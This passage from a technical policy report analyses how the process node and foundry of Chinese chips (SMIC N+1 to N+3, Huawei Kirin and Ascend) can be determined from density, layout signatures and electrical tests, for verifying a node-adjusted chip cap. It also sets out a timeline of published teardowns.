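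### The dispute over SMIC's N+1

In 2022 analysts disagreed about whether SMIC's previous process, N+1, belonged to the 7 nm class. The evidence came from the MinerVa bitcoin-mining chip. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reported many similarities to TSMC's 7 nm process.

The case against calling SMIC's N+1 a 7 nm process relied mainly on pitches. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, Jones (2022) reports that N+1 has a larger fin pitch than TSMC's 10 nm process and the same gate and M2 pitches. Ranked by pitch alone, N+1 would have been a relaxed 10 nm process. In *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, Clarke wrote that the industry had generally considered SMIC's next process after 14 nm to be closer to 10 nm.

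Clarke also pointed to the chip's memory. TechInsights had found that the chip had scaled logic cells but probably not scaled memory cells, and had itself suggested that the chip might be a stepping stone to a "true 7nm process" with both. In a later article, *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, Clarke objected that TechInsights' freely available documents left out the M1 pitch, which Clarke considered one of the key parameters of a process.

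TechInsights concluded that the height and width of N+1's standard cells put it in the same group as the 7 nm processes of Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Jones agreed, calling N+1 a 7 nm "class" process. Its cells are six tracks tall, compared with 8.25 tracks for TSMC's 10 nm process and 8.75 for Samsung's. It also uses a single diffusion break, which TSMC didn't adopt until its second-generation 7 nm process. Jones put N+1's density at 89 million transistors per square millimeter, about the same as the first 7 nm processes from TSMC and Samsung.

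The forum table lists N+1 with a gate pitch of 63 nm and an M2 pitch of 44 nm. With cells 8.25 tracks tall and double diffusion breaks, as in TSMC's 10 nm process, the formula would give about 54 million transistors per square millimetre. At the same pitches, reducing the cells to six tracks raises the density to 75 million, and then changing to single breaks raises it to 89 million. These two changes account for the whole difference between the two sides' conclusions about N+1's logic.

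For a cap that weights logic density, TechInsights and Jones have the better argument. Clarke's point that relaxed pitches mean fewer transistors per unit area is true only if the cell design stays the same. N+1's large gate pitch may still have reflected a real weakness that a density figure doesn't capture, because Jones suspected that SMIC had needed the extra room to get acceptable performance.

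The objection about memory is harder to dismiss. A bitcoin miner needs little memory, so the lack of it on the MinerVa chip doesn't prove that SMIC couldn't make dense memory cells, but it meant that nobody outside SMIC could measure them. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* later settled part of the question by reporting that N+2 supports embedded SRAM and the other elements of a full system-on-chip.

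N+2's memory still lagged behind its logic. Ahmad and Wagner describe its bitcells as unusually large for a 7 nm-class process and estimate that memory shrank by about 19% from N+2 to N+3. Their estimate of 0.0260 µm² for the N+3 cell then implies about 0.032 µm² for N+2, compared with 0.027 µm² for N7. An AI chip with large on-chip memories would therefore hold fewer transistors on N+2 than the process's logic density suggests, which is a good reason to follow Bohr's advice and report SRAM separately.

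### Where the 7 nm class ends

N+3 raises a similar question at the other end of the class. TechInsights found it "substantially less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* (Tom's Hardware). Tom's Hardware inferred that SMIC had hardly changed the gate pitch since N+2, but Ahmad and Wagner's later figures show that it fell from 63 to 57 nm.

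The table applies the same formula to the dense logic cells of each process.

| Process | Gate pitch × cell height | Diffusion break | Density (MTr/mm²) | Source of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+1 | 63 × 264 nm | Single | 88.6 | huemens and hvpc |
| TSMC N7 | 57 × 240 nm | Double | 90.6 | Angstronomics |
| SMIC N+2 | 63 × 252 nm | Single | 92.8 | huemens and hvpc |
| Intel 10 nm | 54 × 272 nm | Single | 100.3 | Angstronomics |
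| TSMC N6 | 57 × 240 nm | Single | 107.7 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 nm | Single | 113.4 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| Samsung 4LPE | 54 × 200 nm | Single | 136.5 | Angstronomics |
| TSMC N5 | 51 × 210 nm | None, but same width as single | 137.6 | Angstronomics |

The lower edge of the 7 nm class is easy to place because N+1 is more than 60% denser than a process with the same pitches and TSMC's 10 nm cell design. The upper edge is less obvious because the density gap between N+3 and N5 (21%) is no wider than the gap between N+2 and N+3 (22%), which are both in the class. Analysts group N+3 with the 7 nm processes mainly because it was developed from N+2 and matches N6.

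If a cap weighted every node in the class equally, a country could get 22% more transistors from the same allowance by moving from N+2 to N+3. The density gap above N+3 may close. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor with a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, the same as N5, without EUV lithography.

### Variants with the same dimensions

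Foundries often improve a process without changing its main dimensions. N7P, a later version of N7, uses the same design rules and cells, so the formula gives 90.6 million transistors per square millimeter for both. WikiChip reports that TSMC made N7P chips about 7% faster, or cut their power use by 10%, through changes that included reshaping the fins and reducing contact resistance. Enforcing a density cap doesn't require telling the two apart, but an inspector asked for the exact process would have to look for small differences in materials and fin shape, using known samples of both for comparison.

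N6 also has the same gate pitch and cell height as N7, but its single diffusion break makes it 19% denser. An analyst who measured only those two dimensions would miss this difference, which matters for a cap. But if a designer moved an N7 chip to N6 and kept the old cells, the layout would still have a density of 90.6 million, and the analyst couldn't detect the move from the diffusion breaks.

N7+ has the same dimensions and type of break as N6, so the formula gives 107.7 million for both. N7+ was TSMC's first process to use EUV lithography, and WikiChip notes that designers have to redo the physical design to move an N7 layout to it. Two processes can therefore have equal densities even if their layouts aren't interchangeable.

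N5 and its refinement N4 probably pose the same problem as N7 and N7P. According to Angstronomics, variants of a process don't normally change the critical dimensions, apart from a small increase in gate pitch to improve yield or speed. Increasing the gate pitch from 51 to 52 nm would lower the density by 2%, which is about as much as the measurement error. A laboratory that finds N5's dimensions in a chip should therefore report "N5 or a close variant" unless it has other evidence.

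Processes from different foundries can also have almost the same density, but an analyst may still be able to distinguish them by gate pitch and cell height. N5 and Samsung's 4LPE differ by less than 1% in density because 4LPE's gate pitch is 6% larger than N5's but its cells are 5% shorter, so the product of the two dimensions is nearly the same. A laboratory should therefore report gate pitch and cell height as well as their product.

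### Several cell libraries on one die

The choice of cells can change a chip's measured density more than a change of process does. N7 has dense cells that are 240 nm tall with a gate pitch of 57 nm, and faster cells that are 300 nm tall with a gate pitch of 64 nm. The faster cells have more fins and hold about 65 million transistors per square millimetre, 29% fewer than the dense cells. Qualcomm used both in its Snapdragon 855 phone processor, but used the faster cells only in one high-speed core. A laboratory that cut only through that core would measure a density well below that of the other 7 nm processes.

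A more serious mistake is possible with N5. Its faster cells have three fins per transistor, a height of 280 nm and a gate pitch of 57 nm, which gives 92.3 million transistors per square millimetre, within 1% of the density of the dense cells in SMIC's N+2. A laboratory that sampled only fast logic in an N5 chip and looked up the density would assign the chip to the 7 nm class. The error is most likely in chips built for speed, which may include AI processors. The country could already have used the lower weight to make about 50% more transistors in any dense logic elsewhere on the die.

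Other measurements would reveal the mistake. The three fins show that the cell belongs to a high-performance library, so the analyst should compare it with other three-fin cells, or keep looking for two-fin ones. The finest M0 wires in N5 repeat every 28 nm, compared with about 40 nm in N+2. The size of the smallest SRAM cell is another check, because it doesn't depend on which logic library the designer chose.

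Rankings can also reverse when the libraries don't match. Intel 4 offers only three-fin cells, at 122.8 million transistors per square millimeter, which is less dense than N5's two-fin cells but a third denser than its three-fin cells. TSMC's 3 nm generation alternates rows with different numbers of fins, so a die may have no single cell height to put into the formula. Ahmad and Wagner name this as one of the formula's limits.

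### Stacked dies and density per footprint

LogicFolding raises Huawei's published density without a finer process. The method bonds dies face to face and connects them with very fine vertical links. Ahmad and Wagner explain that this lets designers split a block of logic between dies, which shortens the wires. Stacking the dies also puts more transistors above each square millimetre of the package, and Huawei calculates density per unit of footprint, the area the stack covers.

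The Kirin 9050 Pro of 2026 is the first commercial chip to use LogicFolding. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim of a 55% increase in transistor density at the same process node. According to He's figures, density rises from about 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the Kirin 9050 Pro.

凤凰网 reports that photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm². If the figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint covers both dies, each square millimetre of silicon holds an average of 119 million. By Huawei's method of counting, that is 23% less than in the unstacked Kirin 9030 Pro, so the gain per footprint comes from using twice as much silicon.

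The photographs also raise doubts about how much logic Huawei has folded. One die holds the main logic and the other mostly memory. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. AMD already sells chips with a separate layer of cache, so the Kirin may be closer to those than to the split logic blocks Huawei describes.

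A commentator cited by 凤凰网 attributes the logic die to N+3 and the memory die to N+2. If that is right, the package contains dies made on two processes, and "the same process node" describes only the logic die. But the attribution rests on die photographs, which can't resolve gate pitches, so a laboratory would need cross-sections of both dies to confirm it.

The method of counting can double the result under a node-adjusted cap. If a weight of 1 again stands for 100 million transistors per square millimetre, and the commentator is right about the processes, counting the footprint once at N+3's density gives 137 weighted square millimetres. Adding the second die at N+2's density gives 249. Weighting the footprint by Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre gives 287.

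Treating each die as a separate piece of silicon gives the figure of 249, which is the most defensible of these figures because a laboratory can check every part of it. But a logic formula is a poor measure of a die that is mostly memory, so the drafters might prefer to weight that die by the size of its SRAM cells.

Footprint figures are just as misleading in comparisons between companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei aims to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre with stacked chips in 2031. They apply Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X and get a theoretical 460 million in 2026. The MI450X is an AI chip that stacks a die from TSMC's 2 nm generation on one from its 3 nm generation. To find the node, an analyst still has to measure the gate pitch and cell height in each die.

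## Identifying the foundry from layout and structure

Gate pitch and cell height place a die in a node class but don't reliably identify its foundry. SMIC's N+3, for example, nearly matches TSMC's N6 and N7+ in both dimensions. Foundries that aim for the same density with similar machines tend to have similar pitches. To identify the foundry, analysts therefore look for layout signatures, which are recurring shapes or arrangements that point to a particular foundry or cell library. The most useful are those that designers take ready-made from the foundry and have little reason to change.

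### Markings, edges and filler shapes

Text on a package is easy to read but rarely identifies the foundry. The marking on the Kirin 9006C, a Huawei laptop processor, includes "2035-CN", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*. The digits mean the chip was packaged in the 35th week of 2020, and "CN" probably means it was packaged in China. The marking on the older Kirin 9000 has "TW", for Taiwan. TSMC made both dies, so reading the letters as the foundry's location would give the wrong answer for the Kirin 9006C.

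Dies often carry text too, drawn in a metal layer, but the designer usually chooses it. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* lists the chip as Hi1980-RTCV100. The prefix points to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, but nothing in the name identifies TSMC, which made the chip.

Bloom, Narahari and Simha, in *Fab Forensics*, proposed that factories log information about their manufacturing process and print it on the chips. This could help an honest factory earn its customers' trust, but it would be less useful to an inspector who can't assume the factory is honest, because the factory prints the record itself.

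The edge of the die can be more informative. The foundry usually supplies the design of the seal ring around the circuits. A saw separates neighbouring dies along a strip of wafer called the scribe line, and part of that strip remains outside the ring. Foundries put alignment marks and small test circuits in the scribe line, and fragments of these can survive the sawing. On the Kirin 9000s, the remaining strip is about 80 µm wide on each side.

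Empty areas of the die can also help identify the foundry. The foundry polishes each metal layer flat, but the surface comes out uneven if some areas have much less metal than others. Software therefore fills the gaps with small dummy shapes that carry no signal. The foundry's rules govern their size and spacing, so the same pattern can appear in chips from unrelated customers.

Memory cells also tend to come from the foundry, but their area alone can mislead. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's high-density SRAM cell is close in size to the one in Samsung's 7 nm and 5 nm processes, so an analyst who compared only area might mistake the foundry for Samsung. The analyst can also compare how the transistors are arranged. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman, 2021) cites earlier work describing six different layouts for the standard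 symmetric six-transistor cell.

### Wiring ratios, contacts and fins

The ratio of M1 wires to gates is one of the easiest signatures to check. In SMIC's N+2 and N+3, three M1 wires fit in the space of two gates, while TSMC's N6 has one wire per gate. The analyst can count the wires and gates in a cut along the fins without knowing the image's scale.

The ratio can rule out some processes, but it can't identify SMIC as the foundry. Ahmad and Wagner list the same ratio, three wires to two gates, for TSMC's N7+, N5 family and first 3 nm process, Intel's 10 nm family, and Samsung's 4 nm and 3 nm families. TSMC returned to one-to-one with N3E, its second 3 nm process, so the ratio can vary within one foundry.

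In N+3, the metal contact to the gate also lands directly above the working part of the transistor, while in N6 it lands off to one side. Both processes use two fins per transistor in their dense cells and a single diffusion break between cells, so these features can't distinguish them. If the designer used cells from an outside supplier, some shapes may indicate the supplier rather than the foundry.

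Fin shape is weaker evidence because N+3 and N6 fins differ so little. Fin shape also changes a lot between generations at the same company. Intel's fins were short, wide and strongly tapered at 22 nm, then became taller, narrower and more upright at 14 nm and 10 nm. An analyst therefore has to compare fins from the same generation, preferably from samples prepared the same way.

The metals that fill the contacts and line the wires can provide evidence that a table of pitches doesn't. In N+3, the M0 wires are tapered and have a bright foot, rich in the lining material, where they meet the layer below. M1 and M2 on the same chip are less tapered. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the shape partly to the tight pitch, so another foundry using a 32.5 nm pitch might produce a similar shape.

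The thick wiring at the top of the die is easy to measure, but it is less clear whether it identifies the foundry. The two highest layers of N+3, M12 and M13, have pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm, the same as in N+2. The match could equally reflect SMIC's habits or Huawei's, because designers have a lot of freedom in the upper layers and the chips that Ahmad and Wagner compared were both Huawei phone processors. Measuring a chip that SMIC made for another customer would help to settle which.

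### Matching a chip against known processes

A reference library is a collection of measurements and images from chips whose origin the laboratory already knows. The analyst measures the same features on the new chip and looks for the entry that fits best. A simple way to score the fit is to divide each difference by that measurement's expected error, square the results, add them and take the square root.

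Suppose a laboratory measures a gate pitch of 57.5 nm, a cell height of 229 nm and an M1 pitch of 38.3 nm, and expects errors of about 1%. The table compares this invented sample with five processes. The M1 pitches for N7+ and N5 are calculated from their gate pitches and the three-to-two ratio.

| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | M1 pitch | Distance from sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 38 nm | 1.3 |
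| TSMC N7+ | 57 nm | 240 nm | 38 nm | 4.7 |
| SMIC N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | 42 nm | 15 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 nm | 210 nm | 34 nm | 20 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 57 nm | 33 |

N+3 is the best match. N6, which is close to N+3 in density, comes last because of its M1 wiring. N7+, also a TSMC process, comes second, and only the cell height separates it from N+3. If the errors were 3% instead of 1%, the distance to N7+ would fall to 1.6 and the sample would fit both foundries reasonably well. The analyst would then need other evidence, such as the memory cells or the filler shapes.

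Researchers who look for counterfeit chips have built more elaborate versions of this comparison. In *Towards a Comprehensive System for Physical Hardware Inspection for Trust*, Lippmann, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) propose comparing a suspect chip with a genuine one by process, design kit, technology and drawn structures.

In *Generating Trust in Hardware through Physical Inspection*, Lippmann, Ludwig and Gieser (2023) turn such similarities into a trust score and illustrate it on a 28 nm process. They stress that the analyst must distinguish real differences in the chip from ordinary manufacturing variation and from flaws introduced by the analysis.

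Checking a chip against one expected process is easier than identifying its maker from among all foundries. The reference library also has to contain correctly labeled entries for the relevant processes. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei was the only customer for N7+, so a laboratory that wants a sample of that process has to obtain an old Huawei chip.

### When the process is new

A library search always returns a nearest entry, even if the chip's process isn't in the library. For the MinerVa bitcoin-mining chip, which SMIC made, that entry could have pointed to the wrong foundry. *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, written by Abt for TechInsights, says the last SMIC node the company had seen before this chip was 14 nm. TechInsights also found many similarities to TSMC's 7 nm process, so the nearest entry by dimensions would probably have been TSMC's. A laboratory needs to decide in advance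 how poor a match must be for it to report "unknown process".

An analyst can then look for features that the foundry has carried over from an older process. Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC changed the gate pitch, the cell height and the pitches of M0, M1 and M2, but kept the three-to-two wiring ratio, the 44 nm pitch of M3 and the pitches of the two top layers. An analyst who knew N+2 would have had good reason to suspect that N+3 came from the same foundry.

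TechInsights has disclosed very little about how it makes such judgements. It attributed the Kirin 9000s to SMIC from "various identifying features on the die", but didn't list them in its announcement. Abt explains that a teardown reveals structures, materials and dimensions, but doesn't specify which of them pointed to SMIC in the MinerVa chip.

By 2023 TechInsights had examined SMIC's 14 nm process and N+1, so it could have compared the Kirin with both. That makes the attribution plausible, and nothing published since has contradicted it. But an outsider can't reconstruct the reasoning from the public statement. In a dispute between states, a laboratory would have to show the features and the reference images side by side.

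### The Kirin 9006C, a match to an older chip

In late 2023 Huawei released the Qingyun L540, a laptop with a processor described as 5 nm. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that some industry experts had speculated that SMIC reached that node by working around US sanctions. TechInsights could investigate the processor with less work because it had already analysed the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on N5 before the sanctions.

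TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* attributes the Kirin 9006C to TSMC "with high confidence". The die has the same process node and stack of wiring layers as the Kirin 9000, and the package is similar. Because upper wiring varies so much between designs, a match through the whole stack suggests the same chip design as well as the same foundry. TechInsights later compared the two packages and stated that both contain the same TSMC 5 nm die.

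The packaging date is consistent with TSMC having made the chip. Tom's Hardware puts it between August 24 and 30, 2020, about two weeks before TSMC legally had to stop supplying Huawei. A date code alone would be poor evidence because anyone can print a false one, but here the silicon supports it. The simplest explanation is that Huawei used a chip from its stockpile.

### The Ascend chips

The Ascend 910, Huawei's 2019 AI processor, is the easy case because TSMC was openly making chips for Huawei at the time. TechInsights took its sample from an Atlas 300T accelerator card and identified the process as TSMC's N7+, which agrees with what was already public. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* dates the study to July 2024, so TechInsights had a reference for the older chip shortly before its findings on the next one became public.

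The foundry of its successor, the Ascend 910B, was harder to identify. Kurnalsalts, an account on X that publishes chip teardowns, posted photographs of both dies. Based on these, Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* that the main die had grown from 456 to 666 mm², while the number of AI cores had apparently fallen from 32 to 25. It said the chip was believed to be made on SMIC's N+1 process. It reasoned that either N+1 was much less dense than N7+ or Huawei had greatly enlarged its cores, and it considered the second unlikely.

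The densities in the previous section don't support that reasoning. N7+ is about 22% denser than N+1, so moving the same logic to N+1 would have enlarged the die to about 555 mm². That is less than half of the actual increase, even before allowing for the missing cores. Huawei must have changed the design considerably, whichever foundry made the chip. TSMC's original N7 has almost the same density as N+1, so the larger die was no better evidence for SMIC than for TSMC.

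In October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had opened at least one of Huawei's accelerators and found a 910B chip made by TSMC. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the unpublished report, and TechInsights declined to comment. The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024) cites a source who described the TSMC chip as one part of a multi-chip system. The finding therefore applied to one particular die and did not establish who had made the others.

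Huawei replied that it had "never launched the 910B chip" and had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions took effect. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Even if both statements were true, the die could still have come from TSMC, because Huawei could have had old stock or used an intermediary.

In *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Tom's Hardware noted that earlier reports had named SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, so even the accounts that favoured SMIC disagreed about the process. Tom's Hardware suggested old stock as one explanation and thought Huawei could not have used an intermediary to get such a complex design made without TSMC noticing.

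TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* relays a Reuters report that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the Huawei product. This is useful corroboration because it comes from outside the teardown, which could show that TSMC had made the die but not who had ordered it.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had received the Ascend 910C and completed its first analyses, without publishing the results. In *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C*, Strom later reported TechInsights' conclusion that some components came from TSMC, Samsung and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Samsung and SK Hynix supplied the high-bandwidth memory.

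Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that the 910C contains two TSMC dies. TSMC responded that the chip used the same die that "this organization" had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one, and that production and sales of those chips had since stopped. TSMC thus accepted the die as its own, which strongly confirms the 910B finding. Its statement also makes it unlikely that the dies came from a pre-2020 stockpile.

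Notebookcheck also writes that Huawei is producing the 910C at SMIC. Public evidence shows that the 910B and 910C samples examined contain TSMC dies, but other units sold under the same names could contain SMIC dies.

A similar disagreement arose over Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor. TrendForce's *Huawei's 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) summarised reports based on another teardown by Kurnalsalts. Some reports attributed the four computing dies to TSMC's 5 nm process and the large input/output die to SMIC, possibly at 14 nm. Others suggested SMIC's N+3 was involved.

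A laboratory could distinguish N5 from N+3 by cutting the chip along the fins and measuring the gate pitch, which is 51 nm in N5's dense cells and 57 nm in N+3. It would have to rule out N5's faster cells, which also have a 57 nm gate pitch but are much taller. Counting M1 wires wouldn't distinguish the two processes, because both have three for every two gates.

### Identifying the factory electrically

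Two factories can run the same process from the same design files and still produce slightly different chips. Chips from one factory may have slightly thinner wires, or transistors that switch on at a slightly lower voltage. Engineers can test for these differences electrically, without opening the package.

Wendt, Koushanfar and Potkonjak (2014), in *Techniques for foundry identification*, extracted the channel lengths and threshold voltages (the gate voltages at which transistors turn on) of a chip's transistors and compared their distributions. Individual transistors vary too much for one to identify a foundry, but the distribution across many of them may have a shape characteristic of the foundry.

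*A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation* (Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of whether a chip's measurements match those of chips from an approved factory. The researchers trained the test separately for each chip design, because a factory's quirks affect different circuits differently. They demonstrated it on two large industrial datasets of measurements from a 65 nm radio chip that Texas Instruments had made in two factories. Few outside inspectors would have such data for someone else's chip.

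In *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, Helinski, Cole and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States give exact error rates. They designed a 350 nm test chip with 512 measurable circuits, which were resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators (loops of logic whose speed depends on the transistors and wires). They had 79 working chips from one factory and 80 from another.

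Most types of circuit identified the factory poorly on their own. The best, a type of capacitor, would have assigned about 4% of chips to the wrong factory, and the worst about 46%. A machine-learning program that combined all the measurements assigned 157 of the 159 chips (98.7%) correctly. The full set of tests took about 13 minutes per chip.

The program may have achieved that accuracy by recognising a production lot rather than a factory. All the chips from the first factory came from one lot, and the program could tell the second factory's two lots apart with 98.8% accuracy. Helinski and colleagues acknowledge that with only three lots their results could be due to chance, and that naming an unknown factory might be harder than choosing between two known ones.

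Talukder and colleagues identified chips from their own memory, without special circuits. When an SRAM cell powers up, it settles at 0 or 1 depending on which of its two halves is slightly stronger. The layout and the manufacturing process both affect the pattern across many cells. On 345 memory chips from five major makers, the method reached an F1 score of 93% for the maker and 71% for the exact part number. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of each maker's chips that the method finds.

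*Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) applies a similar method to DRAM, using variations in its delays. Both methods identify combinations of design and process, which is enough to catch a mislabelled memory chip. To distinguish two factories making the same AI processor, an inspector would want every sample to have the same design, and would need access to the processor's memory before start-up software overwrites it.

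### Tools, lookalikes and licences

Identifying the foundry doesn't reveal which machines it used. Abt writes that "there is no way to specifically identify" the manufacturing tools from a teardown. Ahmad and Wagner likewise don't assign any layer to EUV lithography from the images alone, though the alternating widths of N+3's M0 wires fit quadruple patterning and the wires in N6 fit double patterning.

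In TechInsights' announcement on the Kirin 9000s, its vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, remarked on China's progress without EUV tools. The conclusion that SMIC didn't use EUV presumably rests on what it was able to buy, since the die can't establish this. An agreement that restricted machines as well as chips would need inspections of the machines or records of their purchase.

A deliberate copy would be harder to deal with than an accidental resemblance. A foundry could adopt a rival's pitches, wiring ratio and cell layout, and the most visible signatures would then point to the rival. The copying foundry would have less reason to reproduce the filler shapes, the edge structures or the exact materials. If those point to a different foundry than the cell layout does, the laboratory should report the conflict instead of choosing the foundry that matches more features.

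Licensing creates the same ambiguity without deception. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, a foundry in the Hua Hong group, at the Chinese government's direction. A licensee would normally receive the design rules, logic cells and memory cells along with the process. An analyst examining an HLMC chip could therefore correctly identify the process as SMIC's N+3 but wrongly conclude that SMIC made the chip.

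Chips from different factories might still differ slightly, for example in the fins, the wire linings or the alignment marks at the edge of the die. Electrical tests could also help, since the Texas Instruments study dealt with one design made in two factories. Either approach would require chips that can be reliably traced to each factory. Without such chips, a laboratory should report "SMIC's N+3 process, factory unknown".

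## How accurate and how fast published teardowns have been

TechInsights needed about a day of laboratory work to trace the Kirin 9000s to SMIC's N+2 process. Nothing published since has overturned that finding, or any other in which TechInsights named the foundry of a Huawei chip. The published record is short, and it mixes laboratory results with guesses that other people made from photographs. The delays include time spent getting a chip as well as time spent analyzing it.

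### Timeline of the cases

Few laboratories announce when a chip arrives, so "by" in the table marks a date when the laboratory must already have had it.

| Chip | On the market | Sample in laboratory | First public finding | Fuller report | Later check or correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa miner | July 2021 | By July 2022 | July 2022 | By July 20, 2022 | SemiAnalysis changed its name for the process from N+2 to N+1 |
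| Kirin 9000s | By September 2023 | About a day before the finding | September 2023 | Later, undated | A second figure for die area |
| Kirin 9006C | Late 2023 | By 2024 | 2024 | – | Comparison of packages supported the finding |
| Ascend 910B | Unclear; Huawei denied launching it | By October 2024 | October 2024, through the press | 2024, for subscribers | TSMC accepted the die as its own |
| Kunpeng 930 | By August 2025 | By August 2025 | August 2025 | – | Foundry still disputed |
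| Ascend 910C | By August 2025 | By August 25, 2025 | After August 25, 2025, through the press | August 2025, for subscribers | TSMC said the die was the one found in 2024 |
| Kirin 9030 | Late 2025 | By December 11, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | March 13, 2026 | SemiAnalysis published measurements on June 14, 2026 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | September 7, 2026 | By September 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 (photographs) | – | Account of a cross-section on October 3, 2026 |
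| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | – | None public by early December 2026 | – | – |

News reports about a maker's plans may be right, but they aren't measurements of a chip. In March 2025, for example, DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese outlet that later published Li and Yang's *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (2026), ran a headline saying that Huawei was turning to SMIC's 7 nm process for the Kirin X90, a PC processor.

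### Laboratory time and waiting time

The finding about the MinerVa miner came a year after its chip entered production, and laboratory work probably took up little of that year. According to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, published on July 20, 2022, MinerVa said the chip had been in production since July 2021, and MinerVa's website had carried product details since September 22 of that year. TechInsights bought the chip on the open market and already had three detailed reports when SemiAnalysis wrote about the finding. It must therefore have started work some time earlier, but neither company has said when. Most of the delay most likely occurred because nobody expected to find SMIC's best process in an obscure bitcoin miner.

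When the Mate 60 Pro reached its laboratory in Ottawa, TechInsights announced that it was checking whether the phone's processor used the successor to SMIC's N+1 process. It published its answer after 24 hours of analysis. TechInsights was testing one specific suspicion and had already examined SMIC's two previous processes, so a chip from an unfamiliar foundry would probably take longer.

The first day's announcement gave the foundry, node class and die area, but not the cell height or the type of diffusion break. A later report, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*, describes cells six tracks tall, single diffusion breaks and 13 wiring layers. TechInsights may already have known the cell height and diffusion break type, but outsiders had to wait for the later report to calculate the density.

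The Kirin 9030 teardown went through the same stages, and the dates are clearer. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the foundry and process on December 11, after what it called an exploratory teardown. A memory package in one of the phones Ahmad and Wagner opened has a date code for week 45 of 2025, which began on November 3. If TechInsights' phone was about the same age, roughly five weeks passed between packaging the memory and publishing the finding, including the time to build the phone and get it to Canada.

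The full study, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), came out 92 days after the first finding. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* went further and reconstructed the manufacturing steps and the set of masks. It distinguishes the December work, which established which process SMIC had used, from the later work, which examined how SMIC had carried it out. A node-adjusted cap requires only the identity of the process and a density, so the three months are a poor guide to how long a check would take.

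Measurements took the longest to become public. In December, TechInsights was already offering its subscribers measured dimensions and density comparisons, but the public had no gate pitch or cell height for N+3 until Ahmad and Wagner published theirs 185 days later. Most of that delay came from the paywall, and an inspector with a subscription could have avoided it.

### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2, on September 7, 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). It was the first new Kirin that Huawei had introduced at a flagship launch in six years, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). For the Kirin chips released in between, analysts had to rely much more on the phones themselves.

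Kurnal Insights published die photographs 23 days after the launch. According to 凤凰网, that was the day before Huawei presented its Mate 90 phones, which use the same chip, so the sample probably came from a Mate XT 2.

Three days later, Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* described a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which had hired a laboratory to cut the chip open. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical connections between the chip and its substrate. These connections pass through the lower die to reach the upper one, and the clearance around them takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area.

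Bùi's account also helps show how much logic Huawei has actually folded. Each major block spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the computing circuits are on the upper die, with the caches directly underneath. The lower die can therefore be mostly cache and input/output, as Downing described it, and still be closely connected to the logic above.

Bùi assigns the upper die to N+3 and the lower die to N+2, as an X user had already done from Kurnal's photographs. This agreement is weak confirmation because Bùi also draws on those photographs, gives no gate pitch for either die, and notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

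### Why AI accelerators are slower to appear

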